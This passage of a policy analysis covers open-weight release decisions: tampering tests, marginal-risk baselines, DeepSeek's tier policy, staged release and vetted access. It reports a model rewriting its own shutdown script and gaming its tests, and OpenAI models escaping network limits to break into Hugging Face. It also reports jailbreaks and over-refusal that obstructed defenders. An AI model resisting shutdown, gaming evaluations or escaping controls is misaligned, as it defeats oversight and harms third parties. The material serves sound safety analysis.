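The team mainly compared gpt-oss with one hosted model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a hosted model. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's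 open-weight R1-0528.

Two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during the study. The altered gpt-oss clearly outscored all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench, but on each of the other tests at least one rival scored close to it.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals added no capability. On professional-level competition puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the released model was within the margin of error. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. In many of the failures, the model mismanaged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking.

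OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version had reached High. Wallace and colleagues write that this contributed to the decision to publish.

### Inkling: a tampering test without published scores

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities.

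The internal evaluations of Inkling covered three areas. The first tested the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to use that knowledge. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model's ability to operate tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

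The outside organisations had early access and divided the work by subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

For the dangerous subjects, the company also tested variants of Inkling with their refusals suppressed. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered the capability results insufficient on their own, so it also assessed whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

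The design is broader than OpenAI's, but the company published less evidence. It reports safety scores for Inkling as released, to a tenth of a percentage point, but none for the variants it fine-tuned to be more dangerous, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fine-tuning increased the danger.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813: guardrails off, weights unchanged

The shutdown figures the press reported for DeepSeek's model come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, in five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol.

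In the shutdown test, which is part of the loss-of-control area, the model's environment contains a script for shutting it down, and testers check whether the model rewrites the script to keep itself running. It did so 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about these rates because the model often showed signs of recognising standard tests of this type as tests. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

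The jailbreak results are more relevant to misuse. When testers adapted their attacks to bypass the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia found the model less capable of harm than the best open-weight and hosted models in all five areas. It could still help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests.

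These results describe a model without its provider's protections, but they do not establish its worst-case capability. Concordia had access only through an API, so it did not retrain the weights, and what capability an attacker could add by further training remains unknown. Concordia did check its logs for refusals that could have lowered the capability scores, which reduces one source of error.

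The assessment also came too late to inform the release. Concordia published its findings on 25 November, but the model had been out since 13 August, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026).

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When results were available | Before release | Before release | Three months after release |
| Who ran the tests | OpenAI, with some by SecureBio | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek |
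| Changes to the weights | Refusals removed, then training in biology or hacking | Refusals suppressed, and a fine-tuning study | None |
| Scores after tampering | Published | Not published | None |

Tencent also worked with outside safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), but such tests don't necessarily involve tampering with the model. Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, described earlier, compare two ways of training the model rather than the released model before and after an attack. Of these four companies, only Thinking Machines appears to have reported tests on altered weights.

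*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned, says that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

### From a low score to a decision to publish

A developer that tampers with its own model, gets a low score and publishes the weights is relying on a chain of reasoning:

1. No altered version that the testers built scored above the danger threshold.
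2. So nobody with a similar budget could build one that does.
3. This will still be true while people are using the model.
4. A model that scores below the threshold would not give serious help in a real attack.
5. So it is safe to publish the weights.

The weakest step is the inference from what the testers built to what anyone could build. Testers try only some of the possible modifications, so their best score is a lower bound on C(B). A high score shows that the model can become dangerous, but testers may get a low score only because they missed something. OpenAI acknowledges that its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software or ways of drawing out the model's skills could raise them substantially. This is plausible, since software that tracks time and progress might prevent some of the failures OpenAI observed.

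Testers may also lack data that an attacker has. Wallace and colleagues had plenty of cryptography puzzles for their hacking training but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which a criminal group or an intelligence agency might have. They also did not give gpt-oss the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data.

OpenAI has better training systems and more skilled staff than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Their result may well overstate what a novice could do alone.

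But novices could also use a model that someone else has retrained. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that it was not asked about actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

The argument weakens further over time, because the published weights stay the same while the methods and tools for modifying them improve. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional hacking puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws might manage this many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live network. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford hundreds of attempts. An attacker in late 2026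 can also generate training data with far stronger models than any that OpenAI's testers had in 2025. Even if OpenAI repeats its tests on gpt-oss, it can no longer withhold the weights.

### What the scores measure

Even a perfect estimate of C(B) would be only a test score. Most of OpenAI's biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. One outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal no other test provided. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had also overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

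Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model that finds the answers online looks more capable than it is, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. Concordia saw DeepSeek's model search directly for answers and exploit weaknesses in the test environment. Inflated scores make a developer too cautious. If a model refuses or holds back during a test, its score is too low and the developer becomes too confident, which is worse when the release cannot be undone.

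Developers could also manipulate the process by choosing easy tests or setting the threshold after seeing the results. The usual protection is to publish the threshold in advance. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR considered this the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly met. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss passed easily or narrowly.

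Passing such a test also does not settle whether a developer should publish the model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

### Margins, outside testers and equal effort

One way to allow for what testers miss is a safety margin. If Ĉ is the highest score they reach and t is the threshold, the developer publishes only if:

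Ĉ + δ ≤ t

The margin δ has to cover both the attacks the testers overlooked and the improvements likely while people are still using the model. Nobody has a good way to set it, but past errors suggest roughly how large it should be. When other researchers attacked a model protected by the TAR defence, they raised its hazardous-biology score about 25 points above the average TAR's developers had reported, so a margin of 20 points would have been too small.

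DeepSeek's December policy requires the company to document a safety margin before publishing its most capable models. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a model meets the requirement, much as they are with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds.

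Outside testers can find attacks that a developer overlooked, and they have less reason to want the model to score low. How much they contribute depends on what they are allowed to do. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave OpenAI 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, which led it to add training data on laboratory errors and a new test that was not available online. But METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it reviewed the method without assessing whether the weights should be released. Under its non-disclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

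Concordia was more independent. It designed and ran its own tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. But Concordia had less access to the model than OpenAI's testers had to OpenAI's, because it worked through an API, which does not allow the kinds of tampering that matter most once weights are public. A stronger arrangement would give outside testers the weights before release and let them retrain the model and publish what they find.

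Another way to handle the lower-bound problem is to compare a model with its rivals. If a new technique improves all models by about the same amount, a model that trails its rivals now will still trail them afterwards, even if testers underestimated them all. This requires testers to put equal effort into each model. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do that, so they compared their altered gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

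The mismatch made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. It still came out only slightly ahead, which supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little to what open-weight models could already do. The comparison is not evidence that those models were safe, because their worst-case capabilities remained unmeasured. Even if fine-tuning could have pushed all three rivals past the High threshold, gpt-oss would still have looked like a small addition.

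## Marginal risk: comparing a release with what is already available

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They warn that without this method, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. One may call a model dangerous because it gives accurate information about pathogens, while another calls it harmless because the same information is on the internet.

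Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also made two preliminary analyses. In one, they found that open image models added considerable risk, because people could fine-tune them to make sexual images of a particular person, and non-experts could use the fine-tuned models far more easily than Photoshop. In the other, they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had good tools and the team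 knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this.

The second rating is now out of date, because on Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote working exploits for four out of five recently disclosed flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expected their ratings to change as models improved, so an assessment of marginal risk needs to include a date as well as a baseline.

### How the baseline changes the answer

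If R is the expected harm in a year, the marginal risk of a release is:

ΔR = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

Much of the disagreement about releases concerns what is already available. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best hosted model of the time on practical knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

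Compared with the best open-weight models, gpt-oss added almost nothing, but it probably added a lot compared with web search, since few people with only a search engine could perform nearly as well as an expert. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack.

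A comparison with the best hosted model is harder to interpret, because an attacker gets only what the provider's safeguards let through. The non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks and found it a few months behind the hosted models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. For an attacker without a jailbreak, the slightly weaker model was far more useful. A release can therefore add substantial risk even if a more capable hosted model exists.

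How much risk a release adds depends on how good the safeguards on hosted models are. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of widely applicable jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker can easily jailbreak a hosted model, publishing a similar one adds less risk.

The size of the existing harm matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

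### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 uses two of these baselines. It covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. DeepSeek grades each model separately in each area, because a model that is weaker than its rivals overall may still be more capable in one dangerous skill. The grade determines what the company must do before it publishes the weights.

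| Tier | The model's standing in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | An analysis against fixed red lines, mitigations that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
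| L3 | Equal to or above the hosted frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A single L3 grade triggers the strictest rule. DeepSeek must test every model it plans to publish, whatever its tier, in all four areas and without service-level guardrails, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability.

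The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. 刘 reports that they come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can bring in outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams evaluating a model must be independent of those managing its release. Even so, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants it, and the company keeps the proof of an L3 safety margin in its internal records.

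Moonshot's hacking scores, described earlier, show how the tiers might work. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version made without removing security material solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight model at the time, the released version of Kimi would be L1 on this test and the other version at least L2, so removing the material would have spared Moonshot the red-line analysis and the committee. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, so a single test would not settle a grade. But the example shows that an L1 grade is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a model that can exploit four out of five flaws could get the lowest risk grade if another downloadable model is slightly better.

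The policy soon disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page. Guancha, another Chinese news site, noticed its absence on 4 December and worked from copies that social media users had saved. Press reports up to 5 December included no explanation from DeepSeek and no sign that it had restored the policy. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current that day, without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it. Outsiders can't tell which, and DeepSeek is free to do either because the policy is voluntary.

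### Ten small steps

Suppose a government allows any release that raises the total risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 3%. All ten pass, but together they raise the risk by:

1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.34, or 34%

After 24 releases that each raise the risk by 3%, the risk has doubled, but no developer has broken the rule, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the government had measured every release against the original risk, the second would have failed, since two 3% increases compound to about 6.1%.

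If each release is compared only with earlier ones, small increases in risk can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

The sum assumes that every release adds some risk. Ten equally capable models would add little more than the first, and many releases are less capable than models people can already download. Defences may also improve between releases, but ten releases could come quickly. Moonshot, Thinking Machines, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon alone published six large open-weight models between mid-July and early December 2026.

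One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate a baseline that excludes language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review.

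According to 程, DeepSeek's policy tries to deal with the problem by requiring staff to record both a model's marginal contribution to a risk and its cumulative contribution. These records would at least make the gradual rise in risk visible. But the policy sets no numerical limit on either contribution, so a rising total would not automatically stop a release.

### When each developer's baseline is a rival's release

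The baseline moves even faster when developers measure their models against one another's. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. DeepSeek now compares its models with the strongest open-weight model, which may well be Moonshot's, and Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with hosted models that had been on the market for three months. Each company can truthfully report that it added little risk. A new hosted model also raises the L3 threshold, so a model that DeepSeek could not publish in June might qualify as L2 by September even though its weights have not changed.

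*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The company promised to announce any such change, to remain more protective than the rival, and to make the change only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision, and Anthropic said it would also press for regulation in the United States.

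If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, a second company that holds its model back gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. But to rely on this reasoning, a company has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would make no real difference. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably, because they struggle to measure even their own models. The rival's danger and safeguards are easier to check when its model is open-weight, since anyone can download and test it.

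The last condition can fail even when the comparison is accurate. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and a second release reaches more people. An attacker may also combine two models with different strengths to do more than either allows alone. Williams and colleagues add that one reckless release could prompt many companies to lower their safeguards at once. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

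*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole approach. It argues that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own, and that there are only three to ten frontier developers. If the risk were divided equally among them, each developer's share would be a third to a tenth of the total, which is not negligible if the total is catastrophic. This argument works best for harms that each developer causes separately, and is weaker for misuse of open weights, because one published model can substitute for another.

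### Fixed red lines

The main alternative is a limit that does not depend on what anyone else has released. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes red lines (unacceptable outcomes) from yellow lines (early warnings that call for stronger safeguards). DeepSeek took its red lines from this framework. According to Guancha, there are five red lines across the four risk areas, and these lines take account of where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do.

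Tse and colleagues, who adapted the framework to open-weight models, add a fourth consideration, how well society can withstand the harm. They also argue that developers should set the warning level lower for open weights, which may have no service-level safeguards to reduce the risk.

A fixed limit on absolute risk stops it from rising gradually, but the limit is hard to set. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason developers find marginal risk easier to measure.

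Fixed limits also work badly once a released model has exceeded them. If one company publishes a model that can plan an attack on a hospital, that capability is available to everyone from then on. Forbidding a second, slightly weaker model would barely inconvenience attackers, but it could deprive the hospital's security staff of a cheaper or better-documented tool. A relative test would allow the second model and, by the same reasoning, many after it.

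DeepSeek uses relative tiers to decide which models need a red-line analysis. This saves effort on models that clearly trail the field. But if the strongest open-weight model is already over a red line, a new model just below it is rated L1 and skips the analysis, even though it may be over the line too. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, so a careful evaluator could catch such a model. A simple fix would be to require a red-line analysis whenever the reference model comes close to a line.

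### Benefits of openness

A marginal-risk test and a red line both leave out the benefits of a release, so neither can establish whether the release is worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues list this omission among the limits of their method.

Research benefits most clearly from the release of model weights. Scientists often need the weights to study how a model works internally. They also need the same model to repeat an experiment, and companies regularly retire hosted ones. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive, requires a model without safety filters. But studying how a model picked up a bias requires the training data as well as the weights.

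Open weights also let other companies compete without paying for training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A start-up that downloads such a model can spend its money on a product instead. But this does not reduce concentration among chip makers, and developers of open models usually don't get the user feedback that hosted providers use to improve their models.

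A third benefit is local control. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and can adapt it to a language or specialty that a large provider neglects. It can also decide what the model should refuse.

Finally, security teams can run open-weight models on their own systems to look for flaws and investigate attacks, without depending on a few providers. This is the most disputed benefit, because attackers get the same tools.

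A fair comparison uses the same baseline for benefits as for risks, as the US government's NTIA did in 2024 when it examined the "marginal risks and benefits" of open weights. A developer that dismisses the risk of a release because equally good models are already available cannot consistently credit the release with every benefit of open-weight models, since most of those benefits were already available too. The benefits to count are those the release adds, which may include a lower running cost, a more permissive licence or better performance in a neglected language.

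### Who argues for what

The dispute became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models. On 24 July, Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open-weight models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it, urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

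After critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because those likely to launch biological attacks or cyberattacks are seldom legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter chip controls, and action against large-scale distillation.

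Amodei mainly disagrees with the letter about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He says testing should settle such questions, but it can only partly do so, because a test can measure what a model can do but not how fast a country can vaccinate its population.

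His company has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. It also reports a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

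AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes deliberately keeping open models behind closed ones. It argues that a fixation on safeguards inside models has led to proposals that would discourage open development. DeepSeek's L3 rule is a mild, voluntary way of keeping open models behind, since it holds back only those that reach the frontier in a dangerous area and lack a safety margin.

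Thinking Machines is a clear example of a careful developer that uses a post-AI baseline. It publishes weights, but it tested Inkling first and judged the model's risk against that of existing open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises such decisions for relying on "a moving target" and lacking external oversight.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. They may both be right about different defenders. A technology company with skilled engineers can put a new model to work within hours, but a hospital may take months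 to install an available patch.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Delangue's company, Hugging Face, had recently been through such an attack. In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got past network restrictions during an internal test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wei (2026) writes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that Hugging Face's engineers turned to several leading closed models, which reportedly gave little help because their safety rules could not distinguish the victim from the attacker. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse the attack and trace the abnormal activity.

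Wei is a former chief correspondent of Chinese state television, and the article is an opinion piece whose headline makes a stronger claim than its text. In the text, Wei credits GLM-5.2 with analysis and support for the emergency response, but not with stopping the attack. The Next Web also says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Neither account shows how long the response would have taken without the model.

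The case is still good evidence that refusals hinder defenders. Someone investigating a break-in has to ask about malicious code and stolen passwords, and those questions look much like an attacker's. A filter that blocks such questions protects some potential victims but obstructs others. Running the model locally also let Hugging Face keep details of the breach on its own systems, which was an advantage because the attacking models belonged to one of the main hosted providers.

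The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence that open weights favour defence overall. Hugging Face is one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world and hosts many of these models. GLM-5.2's readiness to answer helped its engineers, but SaferAI recorded the same behaviour as a failure to refuse any dangerous task, and nobody has counted the attackers who benefited from it. By the same-baseline rule, the benefit of GLM-5.2 is also only what it added over the other open-weight models Hugging Face could have used.

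The attack did not come from an open-weight model either. OpenAI controlled the weights and the servers, and its models still got out, so keeping weights private does not prevent every kind of harm. Defenders also may not need public weights to get a model that will answer them. A provider could give known security teams a hosted version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had been approved before the attack began.

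## Forms of access between a hosted service and public weights

A developer can give a model to some people before others, or allow some uses and not others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Developers decide separately whether to vet users, and can do so for both hosted and downloadable models.

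The table adapts these levels and shows which of the three abilities that enforcement requires survive at each.

| Form of access | Noticing a breach | Identifying who did it | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, if the developer monitors its own staff and systems | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners using the provider's servers | Yes, if the provider keeps records | Usually, because the provider has checked who they are | Yes |
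| Hosted service open to the public | Partly | Often only an account | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Partly, because innocent training can also weaken safeguards | Often only an account | Yes, the provider can delete the altered model |
| Weights under agreement | Rarely, unless the recipient reports it | The original recipients, but not people they pass copies to | Only by persuading or suing the recipient |
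| Public weights | Rarely, and usually after the harm | Rarely | No |

The largest loss of control comes when the weights leave the provider's servers, even if only approved people receive them. Solaiman considers vetting an unreliable way to protect a downloadable model, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer can't see when someone passes on the weights. Vetting is still a barrier, since a person without approval has to find someone willing to share them.

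Not everyone can run a model whose weights are public. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible, which depends on cost, ease of use and how well the model suits a person's needs. It estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model would take at least $200,000 worth of chips, and DeepSeek's V3 about $256,000 worth. A chat website requires only a browser, so an unskilled person may find a hosted model easier to misuse than a large downloadable one.

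Cost is a weak safeguard, though, because people can rent chips or use a smaller model. The same study mentions a small version of DeepSeek's R1 that ran on a personal computer.

### Why irreversibility favours staging

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer that starts with a hosted service keeps its choice open, at the price of a delay.

An invented example shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a model provides 10 units of benefit a month once it is public, and stays useful for 24 months. There is a 5% chance that it has a fault that will lead to 1,000 units of harm once people have the weights. The expected value of immediate release is:

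24 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 190

Now suppose the developer hosts the model for the first three months, which provides only half the monthly benefit. If the model has the fault, this period reveals it with probability d, and the developer withdraws the model for good. Otherwise it publishes the weights for the remaining 21 months. The expected value is:

3 × 5 + 21 × 10 × (1 − 0.05d) − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 1,000 = 175 + 39.5d

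Staging is better only if the hosted period reveals more than about 38% of such faults (d > 15 ÷ 39.5), enough to make up for the 15 units of benefit lost to the delay.

Staging can be better than immediate release only because published weights can't be recalled. If they could be, the developer could release them at once and withdraw them after three months if it found the fault. That would be worth 190 + 39.5d, always 15 units more than staging.

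The example assumes that the model does no harm while it is hosted and that the developer never withdraws a harmless model by mistake. False alarms matter a lot because 95% of such models are harmless. If the developer withdraws a harmless model with probability f, the value of staging falls by 0.95 × 210 × f, or 199.5f. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, d has to exceed 0.63 for staging to be the better choice. With a rate above about 12%, staging is the worse choice even if it reveals every fault.

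The developer can limit this loss by continuing to host a suspect model instead of withdrawing it. If hosting provides half the benefit and does no harm, the required d at a 5% false-alarm rate drops from 0.63 to 0.45.

Nobody has measured d for real models, and it probably varies with the type of fault. Ordinary use revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o within days. Deliberate misuse is harder to observe, because a criminal who knows the weights will be released can wait for them. A provider's filters may also block the behaviour it needs to study. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open release would typically leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people might misuse the open model. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data, though some may still not want to be watched.

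The length of the stage also affects how much research can be done before the weights are public. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for about 12 days before publishing the weights, which was enough time to catch an obvious fault but left little for outside research.

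Delay can help even if it reveals nothing about the model, because defenders can use the time to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today may become less risky as the world changes. In the example, if three months of preparation cut the chance of harm from 5% to below 3.5%, staging would be the better choice even with d at zero. But defenders learn partly by working with capable models, and widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company therefore wants to widen access only when the evidence supports it, but quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

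### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

The best-known case of vetted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

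Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer models of this class widely.

By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, on condition that they met its security requirements. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers:

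| Tier | Who can apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers | Defensive work, such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing and other simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only; existing Glasswing members move here | The fewest blocked requests |

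A hospital's security team could apply for the first tier to investigate a break-in, but would need the second to stage a mock attack on its own network. Anthropic's public models would be little use for either task because, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), their safeguards block most cybersecurity work.

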